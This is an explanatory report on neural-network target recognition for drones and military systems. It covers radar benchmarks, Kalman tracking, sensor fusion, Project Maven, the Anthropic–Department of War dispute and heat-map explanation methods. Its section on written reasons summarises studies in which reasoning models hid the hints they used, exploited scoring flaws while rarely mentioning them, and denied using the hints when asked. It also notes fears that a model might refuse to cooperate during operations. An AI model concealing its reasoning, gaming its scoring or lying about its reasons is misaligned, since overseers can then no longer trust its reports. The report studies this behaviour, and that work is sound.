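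People use context too. An analyst who sees a truck in a column on a military road will reasonably think it more likely to be military, and the road is good evidence as long as it remains associated with military traffic. But she can tell a reviewer that she relied on the road, and the reviewer can object that refugees are now using it. A network's developers may not know that it relies on the road until an error reveals this. Geirhos and colleagues also report that people's judgments worsen much less than networks' do when the usual context is missing.

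Collecting more pictures doesn't necessarily help, because a larger collection can contain the same pattern linking the type of vehicle to the surface it is on. Developers have to find pictures that don't fit this pattern, such as military trucks on asphalt, and to do that they must first suspect that the surface matters.

Geirhos and colleagues note that changes invisible to a person can also completely derail a network's output. Bendale and Boult show a photograph of a hammerhead shark that a network labels "scuba diver" after nearly invisible alterations. Roughly, a class score depends on many thousands of pixel values, and tiny shifts in all of them can add up to a large shift in the score. Researchers construct the most striking cases deliberately. Two pictures may look identical to a person reviewing the output but have different labels, so looking harder at the picture won't reveal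 what went wrong.

### Detectors and transformers

A classifier is designed for images already cropped to a single object. A drone's camera captures a whole scene, so many systems use an object detector, a network that draws boxes around objects and gives each box a label and a score. Two-stage detectors, such as Faster R-CNN, propose regions that may contain an object and then classify each region. Others, such as the YOLO family, predict boxes and labels in a single pass, which usually takes less computation.

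Unlike the three-class network above, a detector can treat something as background by returning no box. However, it learns what background looks like from its training scenes, so it may treat an unfamiliar object as background or give it the label of a known class. Designers also set a minimum score for keeping a box, which involves the same trade-off as the radar threshold.

Since about 2020, many vision models have used transformers instead of convolutions. A vision transformer cuts the picture into patches, often 16 pixels wide, and represents each as a list of numbers. Each layer computes how much every patch should contribute to every other patch, then replaces each list with a weighted mixture of all the lists. Unlike the weights in a convolutional filter, these mixing weights change with each picture, so an engineer can't examine them once and know how the model will combine the patches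 of the next picture.

Wang, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *SAMBA*, date the arrival of deep convolutional networks in SAR target recognition to 2016. They say the field later moved to transformers because a convolution combines only neighbouring parts of an image, while a transformer can relate distant parts directly. But a transformer compares every pair of patches in the image, and the number of pairs grows with the square of the number of patches. A square image 224 pixels wide has 196 patches and 38,416 pairs. One twice as wide has 784 patches and 614,656 pairs, sixteen times as many. Wang and colleagues, who work at China's National University of Defense Technology, consider this a serious bottleneck for high-resolution radar. Their own model reads the patches as a sequence, forwards and backwards, so the computation grows only in proportion to the number of patches.

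### Models pretrained on unlabelled pictures

Labelled radar images are scarce, partly because labelling them takes specialists, so developers increasingly pretrain networks on unlabelled images. One method hides most of an image and trains the network to reconstruct the missing part. Another trains the network to produce similar numbers for two different crops of the same image.

*On the Status of Foundation Models for SAR Imagery* (Inkawhich, 2025), a US Air Force Research Laboratory study, describes the result as a feature extractor. It converts any image into a list of numbers but does not assign it a class. A developer who needs classes adds a small final part, the head, and trains it on labelled examples, either leaving the extractor unchanged or adjusting some of its weights as well.

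A standard network of the 2010s had 25 million weights and was trained on about a million labelled photographs. The largest version of DINOv3, a vision model from 2025, has about seven billion weights, and according to *DINO Soars* (2026), its developers trained it on more than a billion unlabelled images.

Pretraining can greatly reduce the number of labelled images a model needs. Inkawhich continued training DINOv2, an older model in the same family, on unlabelled radar images. With ten labelled images of each of 40 vehicle types, the best version classified 52% of test images correctly, compared with 15% for a model that had trained only on photographs. With a hundred images per type, the figures were 83% and 62%. But the best version had also trained on unlabelled images from the same collection as the test images, though not on the test images themselves. A version that had trained only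 on other radar images scored 22% with ten labelled images per type and 61% with a hundred, so its small advantage over the photograph-only model disappeared with more labels. An armed force would get the full benefit only if it already had many images of similar vehicles from the same sensor.

Size alone helped less than training on radar images. Inkawhich compared the models on ten radar tests without further adjusting their weights. DINOv3, with seven billion weights, averaged 34%, a model with 11 million weights that had trained on radar images averaged 60%, and the best adapted DINOv2, with 86 million, averaged 80%. An unadapted DINOv2 grouped images of ten military vehicles by whether they were real or computer-generated rather than by type of vehicle.

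Choosing training images that resemble those in the task does not always work either. *DINOv3* (2025) describes a second seven-billion-weight model, trained on 493 million satellite images. *DINO Soars* reports that this model did worse on GEO-Bench, a benchmark of satellite and aerial imagery, than the version trained on ordinary photographs. Inkawhich found the same on radar images with smaller versions of both models, and suggests that satellite images encourage a model to learn features of scenes, while photographs from the web encourage it to learn features of objects. If so, a model trained on satellite images may be more inclined to use a target's surroundings as a cue, though Inkawhich did not test that.

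Pretraining also makes a model more opaque, probably more because developers can't check all the training images than because the model has more weights. Even an ordinary network has too many weights for a person to read. The developers of a classifier trained on 10,000 labelled images can look through them and notice that all the tanks are on grass, but nobody has looked through a billion unlabelled photographs in this way.

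The people who adapt such a model may also control little of it. In one of Inkawhich's most successful methods, the developer trains about 1.35 million weights and leaves the other 86 million or so unchanged. If the finished classifier behaves unexpectedly, the cause could be the developer's own images or a collection that belongs to another organisation, and the developer may be unable to tell which. The model may be somewhat less dependent on one small collection, however. On a test with unfamiliar scenes, the version of DINOv2 trained without images from the test's collection scored 27% and the version trained only on photographs scored 23%, a small gain given how much less the developer knows about the training data.

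### Networks small enough to carry

A drone cannot rely on a distant server if jamming can cut its radio link, so its neural network has to run on board, on the same battery as the motors. *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications* describes the Russian Lancet, a loitering munition widely used in Ukraine, as reportedly having AI-based autonomous targeting. Public accounts of such weapons seldom describe the network or the processor, but a very large model would be difficult to fit on board.

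A transformer applies most of its weights to every patch of an image. A model with seven billion weights therefore performs about 1.4 trillion multiplications on an image of 196 patches, or about 40 trillion per second on video at 30 frames per second. Its weights take up 14 gigabytes at two bytes each. A model with 86 million weights needs about a hundredth of the computing and 0.17 gigabytes, so it can run on a smaller computer that weighs less and gives off less heat.

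Developers can train a small network directly or derive one from a large model. In distillation, they train the small network to reproduce the large model's outputs. DINOv3 uses this method to derive a version of its satellite model with about 300 million weights for users with low computing budgets. Engineers can also store each weight less precisely, for example in one byte instead of two. Both methods can change some outputs, so test results for the large model do not automatically apply to the version installed in the weapon.

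Shrinking the picture also saves computing but loses detail. In the satellite images used for DINOv3, each pixel covers 0.6 metres, so a five-metre car is about eight pixels long. Halving the picture's width and height leaves the car about four pixels long, with little detail to distinguish a pickup truck from a light military vehicle.

A small network is not necessarily less accurate than a large one, as the 11-million-weight radar model showed. Moving to a small network solves a problem of power and hardware weight, but it leaves the model about as opaque, since 11 million weights without meanings are nearly as hard to interpret as seven billion.

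### What benchmark scores measure

For more than 25 years researchers have tested radar recognition mainly on MSTAR, a set of images of ten military vehicles that US military laboratories released in the 1990s. In the standard test, a network trains on images taken with the radar pointing 17° below the horizontal and then labels images taken at 15°. Networks now score about 99%, and Liu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *ATRNet-STAR*, regard the benchmark as saturated. They also consider it unrealistic because the vehicles sit on grass in the centre of the image. They spent nearly two years collecting a replacement, with 40 types of civilian vehicle in five kinds of surroundings.

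One test divides the images at random, so training and testing conditions match. Another trains the network on images from sandstone and bare soil and tests it on images from a city, a factory and woodland. Random guessing would score 2.5%.

| Model | Source | Matched conditions | New surroundings |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT, a transformer | Liu and colleagues | 76.4% | 12.9% |
| ConvNeXt, a convolutional network | Liu and colleagues | 96.0% | 16.5% |
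| SARATR-X, pretrained on radar images | Liu and colleagues | 96.4% | 19.5% |
| HDANet, which also learns to outline the vehicle | Liu and colleagues | 89.1% | 33.6% |
| DINOv2, adapted to radar images | Inkawhich | 98.2% | 27.1% |
| The same, with unlabelled images from this benchmark | Inkawhich | 99.4% | 47.6% |

The two sources average their results slightly differently, so small differences between them mean little. The last figure also overstates that model's performance, because the model had already trained on some of the test images without their labels.

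ConvNeXt has a higher matched score than HDANet but half its accuracy in new surroundings. The matched scores are probably too high as well. Shaya points out that images of one vehicle from neighbouring directions are nearly duplicates, and a random split puts some of them in the training set and others in the test set. Accuracy also falls as the test angle moves away from the training angles. In Shaya's experiments with a fixed amount of training data, accuracy was 83 to 89% when the test angle matched a single training angle. It averaged 57% when the nearest training angle was 15° away, 39% at 30° and 26% at 45°.

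Detectors lose accuracy in the same way. Benchmarks usually count a detection as correct if its box and the true box share at least half of the area that they cover together. Two boxes of ten by ten pixels pass if they are offset horizontally by three pixels, because they share 70 of 130 pixels, but fail at four, where they share 60 of 140. Liu and colleagues used this rule to score detectors on a measure that combines missed and false detections, where 100 is perfect. The single-stage YOLOv10 scored 91.7 in matched conditions and 21.5 in new surroundings, while the two-stage Faster R-CNN scored 88.3 and 35.5. They found two-stage detectors more robust under most changes of condition, a disadvantage for designers who prefer single-stage detectors because they need less computing.

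For aerial photographs, *DINO Soars* reports that DINOv3 outperformed models built for earth observation on GEO-Bench, although DINOv3 used only visible colours and the other models used every available band. Much of this field concerns land cover, and one test in *DINOv3* is to estimate the height of forest canopies in France. Success on such tasks is weak evidence that a model can tell an army truck from a delivery van.

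The radar scores also don't show whether a network can tell military vehicles from civilian ones, because MSTAR contains only military vehicles and the main tests of the newer benchmark contain only civilian ones. Every test image contains a vehicle of a known type, so the tests don't measure how often a network mistakes a shed or an unfamiliar tractor for a target.

In one test, Liu and colleagues mixed their 40 civilian vehicle types with the ten military ones, and SARATR-X scored 85%. But the two sets were recorded by different radars, in different countries, about thirty years apart. A network could learn to tell the military vehicles from the civilian ones using differences between the recordings rather than between the vehicles.

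## Combining sensors, tracks and text

The benchmarks test a network on one picture at a time, but a weapon or a targeting staff usually has many frames of the same vehicle, readings from several sensors, and sometimes written reports. Combining these sources can correct the errors of each, provided the errors are unrelated.

### One step of a track

A track is a running estimate of where an object is and how it is moving. Every measurement contains some error, so the software combines each new one with its existing estimate. Most trackers use some version of the Kalman filter, a method from 1960 that alternates between predicting the object's position and correcting the prediction with a new measurement.

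Suppose a truck is tracked at 1,000 metres along a road, with a typical error of 3 metres, moving at 15 metres per second. One second later, the filter predicts a position of 1,015 metres. It also increases the uncertainty, because the driver may have braked or sped up. Filters store uncertainty as a variance, the square of the typical error, because variances can be added. The old variance is 9, so if the designer allows 16 for the driver's behaviour, the prediction has a variance of 25, or a typical error of 5 metres.

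The radar now measures the truck at 1,025 metres. Its typical error is 10 metres, a variance of 100. The filter gives this measurement a weight of

*K* = 25 / (25 + 100) = 0.2

and moves the estimate a fifth of the way from the prediction to the measurement, to 1,017 metres. The new variance is (1 − 0.2) × 25 = 20, a typical error of about 4.5 metres, which is better than the prediction or the radar alone. A radar with a typical error of 5 metres would have received a weight of 0.5 and moved the estimate to 1,020 metres. Real filters estimate position and speed together, but the principle is the same.

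An engineer can check all of this with a pocket calculator. However, the filter's stated uncertainty depends only on the variances the designer entered, not on the measurements. If this radar always reads 10 metres too far, the estimate will drift until it is also 10 metres off, while the filter still reports a typical error of about 6 metres.

### When a label moves to another vehicle

When there are several vehicles on the road, the software must also match measurements to tracks. A mistake in this step, called data association, can give one vehicle another's label.

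Suppose a military truck is at 1,000 metres and a civilian bus at 1,010 metres, both moving at 15 metres per second, when they disappear under a long bridge. Four seconds later, the filter predicts the truck at 1,060 metres and the bus at 1,070. The sensor detects two vehicles, at 1,063 and 1,072 metres. Tracking software commonly picks the pairing with the smallest sum of squared distances. Matching the truck's track to the vehicle at 1,063 metres gives a sum of 3² + 2² = 13, and matching it to the one at 1,072 gives 12² + 7² = 193, so the software picks the first pairing. But the truck overtook the bus under the bridge, so the bus now carries the label "military vehicle" and the truck's whole history.

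The classifier may correct this error as it scores new images of the bus, but how soon depends on how the software uses old scores. If it averages them over the whole track, and the truck scored 0.91 for "military vehicle" while the bus scores 0.10, then after ten minutes of tracking the truck, the average stays above 0.5 for about another ten minutes. Designers can give recent frames more weight, compare the vehicles' appearance before and after the gap, or discard the label whenever the tracked vehicle goes out of sight. Comparing appearance requires another network, and discarding labels also removes many correct ones.

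If a person approved the truck as a target before the bridge, the system probably stored an approval of the track, so the approval moves to the bus too. A log of the two costs, 13 and 193, would show exactly why the software made its choice, but not that one vehicle had overtaken the other.

### Two sensors that agree

Fusing different sensors raises a similar problem. On the road where 1% of vehicles are military, suppose a thermal classifier flags 95% of military vehicles and 5% of civilian ones. A military vehicle is then 19 times as likely to be flagged as a civilian one. By Bayes' rule, a flag multiplies the odds that a vehicle is military by 19, from 1 to 99 to 19 to 99. The probability that a flagged vehicle is military is therefore 19 / (19 + 99), or about 16%, as in the earlier example.

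Now add a radar classifier with the same error rates. If its errors have nothing to do with those of the thermal one, its flag multiplies the odds by 19 again:

1 × 19 × 19 to 99 = 361 to 99, or about 78%.

Two mediocre sensors have turned a poor guess into a fairly good one, and a third independent sensor would bring it to almost 99%.

The second multiplication is valid only if the radar's errors are independent of the thermal classifier's. Suppose that both classifiers react to any large vehicle with a hot engine and a metal body. Then the radar flags every vehicle that the thermal sensor flags, a tractor included. Its agreement adds no information, and the chance that the vehicle is military is still 16%. Most real cases probably lie somewhere between. The table counts 10,000 vehicles, 100 of them military:

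| Share of the thermal sensor's false flags that the radar repeats | Civilian vehicles flagged by both | Share of double flags that are right |
|---|---|---|
| 5% (independent) | about 25 | 78% |
| 20% | 99 | 48% |
| 50% | about 248 | 27% |
| 100% (same cause) | 495 | 16% |

Both sensors flag about 90 of the 100 military vehicles in every row except the last, where they also agree on every military vehicle. If the sensors share just one mistake in five, the 78% falls to close to 50%.

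Errors in different sources often share a cause. Two networks may have trained on the same pictures of military trucks on dirt roads and so learned the same shortcut. Two radars of the same type may suffer the same interference, as perhaps happened when two Patriot batteries reported the same nonexistent missile in 2003.

### A readable rule with unreadable inputs

The fusion rule is simple enough that an operator could check every step of a trace such as "prior 1 to 99, thermal × 19, radar × 19, result 78%". The trace would look the same whether or not the sensors were independent, because each factor of 19 comes from testing one classifier separately.

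Someone who could read both classifiers might notice that they use the same features. With two neural networks, testers have to run both on the same vehicles and count how often they are wrong together. If the radar repeats a fifth of the other sensor's false flags, the two sensors together flag 90% of military vehicles and 1% of civilian ones. A flag from both therefore multiplies the odds that a vehicle is military by about 90, not by the 361 that independent errors would give. This correction doesn't require looking inside either network, but it holds only for the kinds of vehicle and surroundings in the test.

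A network's score also reflects the mix of vehicles in its training set. A score of 0.95 for "military" corresponds to odds of 19 to 1. If nine in ten training pictures showed military vehicles, the odds were already 9 to 1 before the network processed the picture, so the picture contributed a factor of only about 2. A fusion rule that multiplies by 19 counts the training mix as evidence. On the road with 1% military traffic, the correct probability that the vehicle is military is about 2%.

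Designers can instead feed all the sensors' data into one network, which learns how they relate. This may well be more accurate, since the network can learn, for example, that a hot patch matters more when the radar shows an engine in the same place. But nobody can then tell how much each sensor contributed to the label, because the network leaves no record of it.

### The Maven Smart System

Armed forces also combine data from far more than two sensors for people to use. The Pentagon launched Project Maven in April 2017 to help analysts search drone video, and by that December its staff had labelled 150,000 images to train the first networks. Google was the original contractor. According to Newsmax's *AI at War* (2026), more than 3,000 Google employees signed a letter of protest in 2018, and the company did not renew the contract. Palantir, a data-analysis company, later became the main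 contractor.

The program's user interface is the Maven Smart System. *Palantir wins contract to expand access to Project Maven AI tools* (Albon, 2024) reported a five-year contract to extend the system to thousands of users at five combatant commands, the headquarters that run US military operations. By March 2026, nearly 25,000 US personnel were using it.

Maven, which an official at a Washington think tank described to Newsmax as "essentially an overlay", collects satellite images, drone video, radar, intercepted communications and reports on troop positions, and displays them together. By 2024, US Central Command, which covers the Middle East, had connected 179 data sources. Recognition software draws yellow boxes around potential targets, and blue boxes mark friendly forces and places where strikes are prohibited. Staff can approve or reject a target, rank it, see which aircraft and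 munitions could reach it, and send the decision to the unit that will fire.

Maven is a decision-support system, but it connects directly to weapons. One targeting officer estimated that he could decide on 80 targets an hour with it and 30 without it, or one every 45 seconds instead of every two minutes.

A satellite detection and a written report that point to the same building are separate evidence only if the analyst who wrote the report had not already seen the detection, but they look like two pieces of evidence on a map either way. With 179 sources, such dependencies are hard to trace even when every item has a note of its origin, and 45 seconds leaves little time to read the notes.

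Maven's largest known test began on 28 February 2026, when the United States and Israel attacked Iran. News' *US used AI-powered system to identify targets in Iran* (2026) cites a Washington Post account in which two people familiar with the program said Maven had generated hundreds of possible targets, given their coordinates and ranked them by importance. It also analysed the results of strikes. O'Connor's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (2026) reports that more than 1,000 targets had been struck with Maven's help in the first 24 hours, and 13,000 after a month.

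Those figures measure speed. Judging the software also requires knowing how many of its proposals the staff rejected and how many approved ones were wrong. The Pentagon and Palantir declined to comment to Newsmax on its performance. NDTV's *When Death Strikes 900 Times In 12 Hours* (2026) quotes a Central Command spokesman as saying that AI "helps soldiers make smarter decisions faster". Steven Feldstein, a former US deputy assistant secretary of state, told O'Connor that commanders mainly use such systems to generate as many potential targets as possible, and that the systems do not address whether more strikes bring victory.

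*Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026), an investigation for the monitoring group Airwars, examined Maven's first use in Somalia and found no evidence that the program had reduced harm to civilians. Civilian harm rose after the software arrived. This does not prove that the software caused the rise, since a change in the number or kind of strikes could produce the same pattern, but it counts against the claim that better recognition by itself makes strikes safer.

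### What language models add

In late 2024 the Pentagon began adding large language models to Maven, starting with Anthropic's Claude. These models write text one short piece at a time. At each step, the model computes a score for every piece in its vocabulary, converts the scores to probabilities with softmax, and uses them to pick the next piece. Training on enormous amounts of text has set the model's weights so that the continuation usually makes sense.

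Language models let Maven staff ask questions in ordinary English and get summaries of reports they would not have had time to read. According to Newsmax, this opened Maven to a much wider range of users. The program has used several models. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, has credited a version of xAI's Grok with supporting strikes on 2,000 targets in 96 hours of the Iran war, so Claude was probably not the only model involved.

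A vision-language model accepts images as well as text. It converts patches of an image into the same kind of number lists that it uses for words, then generates text about them. Because it has no fixed list of classes, it can identify a combine harvester by name, and it can identify whether any vehicle in the image carries a red cross, although nobody trained a class for that.

The model is harder to test because it has no fixed list of categories. The questions "Is this a military vehicle?" and "What is this vehicle?" may produce different answers about the same picture, so each wording is in effect a separate classifier with its own false-positive rate. Text can also make the inputs less independent. If a model is given a report of an armoured column and then describes a blurred image as armoured vehicles, its description partly repeats the report. Counting it as confirmation is the mistake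 in the last row of the table. In *AI Warfare Is Outpacing Our Ability to Control It*, Hehir (2026) argues for binding rules on such systems and warns that staff could approve a partly invented assessment in seconds.

### Whether the written reasons are the real ones

Unlike a classifier, a language model can also write reasons for its output when asked. It might write that an object is a military vehicle because it has a turret and is travelling in a convoy. Commanders and lawyers want such statements, but their value as explanations depends on their faithfulness, meaning how accurately they describe what produced the output.

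If the model gives a label such as "military vehicle" before its reason, the reason cannot have produced the label. The reason is a likely continuation of text that already contains the label. If the reason comes first, it becomes part of the input from which the model computes the label, so it can affect the label. Even then, the label may depend mainly on something the reason leaves out.

Researchers can test whether a model's stated reasons reflect what determined its output by changing the input and checking whether the reasons mention the change. Chen, Benton and colleagues at Anthropic did so in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025). They gave models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint to the answer, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favoured option A, or an answer hidden in the question's metadata. When the hint changed a model's answer,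 Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in its written reasoning 25% of the time on average, and DeepSeek R1 39%. In a separate experiment, models learned to exploit a flaw in the scoring of their answers. They exploited it in more than 99% of cases, but in most of the test environments they mentioned it less than 2% of the time.

In *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025), Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues tested models without hints, asking whether X is bigger than Y and, separately, whether Y is bigger than X. Some models answered yes to both and wrote a plausible argument each time, so the arguments can't have determined the answers. This happened in 13% of question pairs for GPT-4o mini but only 0.04% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet with extended reasoning. Newer models did much better on this test, though the same Claude model usually didn't mention the hints it used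 in the other study. In *Reasoning Models Will Blatantly Lie About Their Reasoning* (January 2026), William Walden extended the hint experiments by asking models directly about the unusual material in their questions. The models often denied relying on hints that the experiments showed they had used.

The evaluation organisation METR reached a more favourable conclusion in *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite "Unfaithfulness"* (2025). It repeated the hint experiment with clues so complicated that a model had to work through them in writing, and the written reasoning nearly always showed that the model had used the clue. A model has more trouble hiding an influence that needs many steps than one that takes no effort.

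None of these experiments used sensor images or military tasks. If their results carry over, a model's written steps are probably less informative about how it labelled a picture, which is the part that most needs explaining, than about how it combined a dozen reports. This is because a model can recognise a picture without writing any steps.

A model's stated reason for a label can be useful even if it doesn't reflect how the model produced that label, because a person can check it against the image. If the stated reason is a turret and the image shows none, the reviewer has caught an error. If there is a turret, the label is better supported, but the reviewer still doesn't know whether the model relied on the turret or on the dirt track under the vehicle, and so can't tell whether it will label the next vehicle correctly.

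### The dispute between Anthropic and the Department of War

In 2026 Anthropic and its largest military customer, the US Department of War (the administration's name for the Department of Defense), quarrelled publicly over the reliability of these models. Anthropic's contracts with the department had always excluded lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. In late 2025 the department asked the company to drop all restrictions and accept any lawful use.

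The Department of War (2026) memorandum of 9 January, signed by Secretary Pete Hegseth, requires models "free from usage policy constraints that may limit lawful military applications". It orders officials to put "any lawful use" language into every AI contract within 180 days. It also says that the risks of moving too slowly "outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment", where alignment means agreement between a model's behaviour and what people intend.

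Anthropic accepted most of the changes but kept its two exceptions. Its chief executive gave the reasons in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (Amodei, 2026). He wrote that current frontier models are "simply not reliable enough" to power fully autonomous weapons, and that such weapons could not be relied on to show the judgment of trained troops without guardrails that do not yet exist. But he called partially autonomous weapons vital and thought that fully autonomous ones might prove critical to national defence. He also said that the department had not accepted an offer of joint research on reliability. He objected to domestic surveillance on civil liberties grounds.

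On 27 February, President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth announced that he would designate the company a supply-chain risk. The US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) reproduces the post in which Hegseth accused Anthropic of trying to "seize veto power over the operational decisions of the United States military". It also quotes a memorandum in which Under Secretary Emil Michael wrote that the department would have to operate "a black box controlled by a hostile party", and that the company might disable or alter the model during a military operation.

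Amodei (2026), in *Where things stand with the Department of War*, replied that no private company should take part in operational decisions and that the exceptions concerned broad areas of use. The two sides also disagreed about how an exception would work in practice. Michael later declared that Anthropic's leaders had told him the department would have to call the company for permission in real time before crossing one of its limits. If that is true, the department's worry about a veto is easier to understand, but the California court found no evidence that Anthropic had sought any operational restriction beyond its usage policies.

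The courts have split. In August the California court ruled that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its public criticism. It noted that Anthropic cannot access, alter or shut down a model once the department has deployed it, and that the government had conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model. On 25 September a federal appeals court in Washington upheld a separate designation under a different statute. Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War's Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) explains that the majority held that this law requires no hostile intent, and that the department could reasonably fear a model that refused to cooperate during an operation. Claude had earlier refused to answer some questions from researchers at another agency. One judge dissented on intent. Anthropic asked for a rehearing on 13 October,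 and the case was still open in November, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

Anthropic argued that its developers could not vouch for how their model would behave in a weapon, and the department argued that it could not see what the developers' training had put into the model. Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA* (2026) reports that the appeals court treated the training method as a source of risk, even if the developer has no access to the model after deployment. That reasoning seems to apply to every supplier of a large model, including those that accept any lawful use.

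A model of Claude's size would not fit on a small drone, so the dispute was probably about a server that selects targets and passes them to separate weapons with no person in between. Anthropic's exception never covered Maven with a person approving each target. Claude was already proposing targets, although Anthropic considered it too unreliable to select and engage them.

Palantir's chief technology officer has since named models from xAI and OpenAI, and openly available ones such as Nvidia's Nemotron, as Claude's replacements in Maven. The January memorandum also calls for new models to be in service within 30 days of their public release. Whatever staff learned about Claude's typical mistakes may not apply to its successors, and they will have about a month to find out before the next model arrives.

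## Explaining a network's output after it is given

Unlike a language model, which can at least write a reason for its label, an image classifier returns only a score for each class. Engineers who want to explain a label therefore run a separate method on the network afterwards, which produces a "post-hoc explanation". Most of these methods produce a heat map, a coloured layer over the picture that is meant to be brightest over the areas that influenced the score most. A heat map can look convincing and still have little to do with the network. With careful checks, though, researchers have used these methods to expose a serious flaw in MSTAR, the radar benchmark on which networks score about 99%.

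### Gradient maps

To make a gradient map, the software takes a network, a picture and a class, and calculates how much the class score would change if each pixel were slightly brighter. It uses the backward calculation from training but leaves the weights unchanged. The result is a grey, usually speckled image in which the brightest dots are the pixels that most affect the score.

If the score is a simple weighted sum of the pixels, the gradients are the weights themselves, and the map is a complete explanation. In a deep network, the gradients describe only the effect of very small changes to the pixels. Suppose the score for "military vehicle" rises with the brightness of a hot engine patch until the patch reaches 1, and then stays flat. If the patch has a brightness of 3, making it slightly brighter does not change the score, so the gradient is zero and the map is dark at the engine,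 although the engine raised the score.

Integrated gradients, a method from 2017, avoids this by starting from a reference picture, usually a black one, and brightening it in small steps until it becomes the real picture. The software averages each pixel's gradient over the steps and multiplies it by the pixel's total change. In the example, the gradient is 1 for the first third of the steps and 0 for the rest, so the average is 1/3. The total change is 3, so the patch gets a credit of 1, which is what it added to the score.

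In radar images, the ground behind a vehicle appears as a black shadow because the beam can't reach it. The shadow's pixels barely differ from the black reference, so they get almost no credit even if the network relies on the shadow's shape. *SAR ATR Analysis and Implications for Learning* (Bauer, Gonzalez and colleagues, 2024), a study from Sandia National Laboratories in the United States, advises care with claims about how networks use shadows.

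### Grad-CAM

Grad-CAM (gradient-weighted class activation mapping) uses the network's last convolutional layer instead of the pixels. That layer produces small grids, each showing where in the picture one filter responded. The software calculates how much the class score would change if each value in a grid were slightly larger, and averages these changes to get one weight for that grid. It then multiplies each grid by its weight, adds the grids together, replaces negative sums with zero and stretches the result over the picture.

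Suppose the last layer of a small network has two filters, A and B, and each produces a two-by-two grid. A's grid has a 4 at the top right, and B's has a 3 at the top left and a 1 at the bottom right. All other cells are 0. If A's weight is 0.5 and B's is −0.2, adding the weighted grids gives 2.0 at the top right, −0.6 at the top left, −0.2 at the bottom right and 0 at the bottom left. Only the top right is above zero, so the heatmap highlights only that quarter of the image.

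Grad-CAM shows the viewer a smooth coloured blob, which is easier to read than speckle. MathWorks, whose MATLAB software includes a Grad-CAM function, suggests using it to check that a network is "focusing on the right parts of the data". However, the blob is coarse. In a typical network with pictures 224 pixels wide, the last grids have seven by seven cells, so each cell covers 32 by 32 pixels. In a satellite image with 0.6-metre pixels, each cell is about 19 metres wide, so a truck and the dirt track under it fall into the same cell and Grad-CAM cannot separate them.

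Setting negative sums to zero can also leave a Grad-CAM map almost blank. *Architecture-Aware Explanation Auditing for Industrial Visual Inspection* (2026), which examined networks that find defects in silicon wafers, shows a map that is almost uniformly dark. For transformers, which have no convolutional grids, researchers often use attention rollout, which combines the mixing weights of all the layers. In its basic form, it doesn't use the class scores, so an image's map for "tank" is identical to its map for "bus".

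### Local surrogate models

Other methods hide parts of the image and record how the network's score changes. They use only the network's inputs and outputs, so a buyer can apply them to a model whose supplier keeps the weights secret. The simplest, occlusion, blacks out one patch at a time.

LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations) divides a picture into regions, makes many copies with random sets of regions hidden, and runs the copies through the network. It then finds the weighted sum, with one weight per region, that best reproduces the network's scores, counting copies that resemble the original picture more. This weighted sum is a local surrogate model, a simple model that imitates the network near this one picture. LIME shows the viewer the regions with the largest weights.

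Suppose that the regions are just the vehicle and the background, and that a network gives these scores for "military vehicle":

| Visible part of the picture | Score |
|---|---|
| Neither | 0.10 |
| Vehicle alone | 0.30 |
| Background alone | 0.60 |
| Both | 0.95 |

If all four versions count equally, the best weighted sum starts at about 0.06 and adds 0.275 if the vehicle is visible and 0.575 if the background is visible. It gives 0.91 instead of 0.95 for the whole picture, and 0.06 instead of 0.10 for the empty one. The errors arise because the vehicle and the background together raise the score by more than the sum of their separate effects, which a weighted sum cannot capture. With dozens of regions such errors can be much larger, and the map doesn't show them.

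### Shapley values

In 1953 the mathematician Lloyd Shapley proposed a way to divide winnings fairly among players who had cooperated. Researchers apply it to pictures by treating the regions as the players and the score as the winnings. A region's Shapley value is the average amount it adds to the score over every order in which the regions could appear. For region *i* out of *n* regions,

*φ*ᵢ = Σ [ |*S*|! × (*n* − |*S*| − 1)! / *n*! ] × [ *v*(*S* with *i*) − *v*(*S*) ],

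where the sum runs over every set *S* of regions that does not contain *i*, |*S*| is the number of regions in the set, and *v*(*S*) is the score when only those regions are visible.

Two regions can be added in two orders. If the vehicle is added first, it raises the score from 0.10 to 0.30, an increase of 0.20. If it is added after the background, it raises the score from 0.60 to 0.95, an increase of 0.35. Its Shapley value is the average, 0.275. The background adds 0.50 if it comes first and 0.65 if it comes second, so its value is 0.575. The two values add up to 0.85, the difference between the scores for the whole picture and the empty one. The background therefore accounts for about two thirds of the increase, although the label "military vehicle" and its score of 0.95 appear to describe the vehicle.

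These are the same numbers that LIME gave, but with more regions the two methods generally differ because they weight the combinations differently. Exact Shapley values also take much more computation as regions are added, since each combination needs a run through the network and twenty regions have about a million combinations. The usual software, SHAP, therefore estimates the values from a sample of combinations. One version, KernelSHAP, fits a weighted sum as LIME does, but weights the combinations so that the result approximates the Shapley values.

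All of these numbers depend on what fills the hidden regions, because a network needs some value in every pixel. Suppose that the scores above came from filling them with black, and that with grey noise instead the vehicle alone scored 0.55. The vehicle's value would rise to 0.40 and the background's would fall to 0.45, almost eliminating the background's lead even though the network and the picture are the same. Neither filling is the correct one, so a Shapley value means little unless the user knows which filling produced it.

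### Counterfactual examples

A counterfactual example is a changed version of the input that the network labels differently. In the fictitious radar rules, the counterfactual was an object that had turned five degrees further away. For an image, the viewer sees the original and the altered picture side by side, each with its label.

The smallest change to an image that reverses its label is usually as hard to see as the one that made a network label a hammerhead shark "scuba diver", so it explains little. Suppose that a network's scores for "tank" and "truck" differ by 1.0, and that changing any one pixel by one of 256 brightness levels changes the difference by 0.001. In an image of 128 by 128 pixels, shifting all 16,384 pixels by less than a tenth of a level, each in the right direction, would reverse the label. Researchers therefore allow only changes that a person can recognise, such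 as swapping the background, or use an image generator to make a realistic alternative. If the generator changes other details too, the viewer may attribute the new label to the wrong one.

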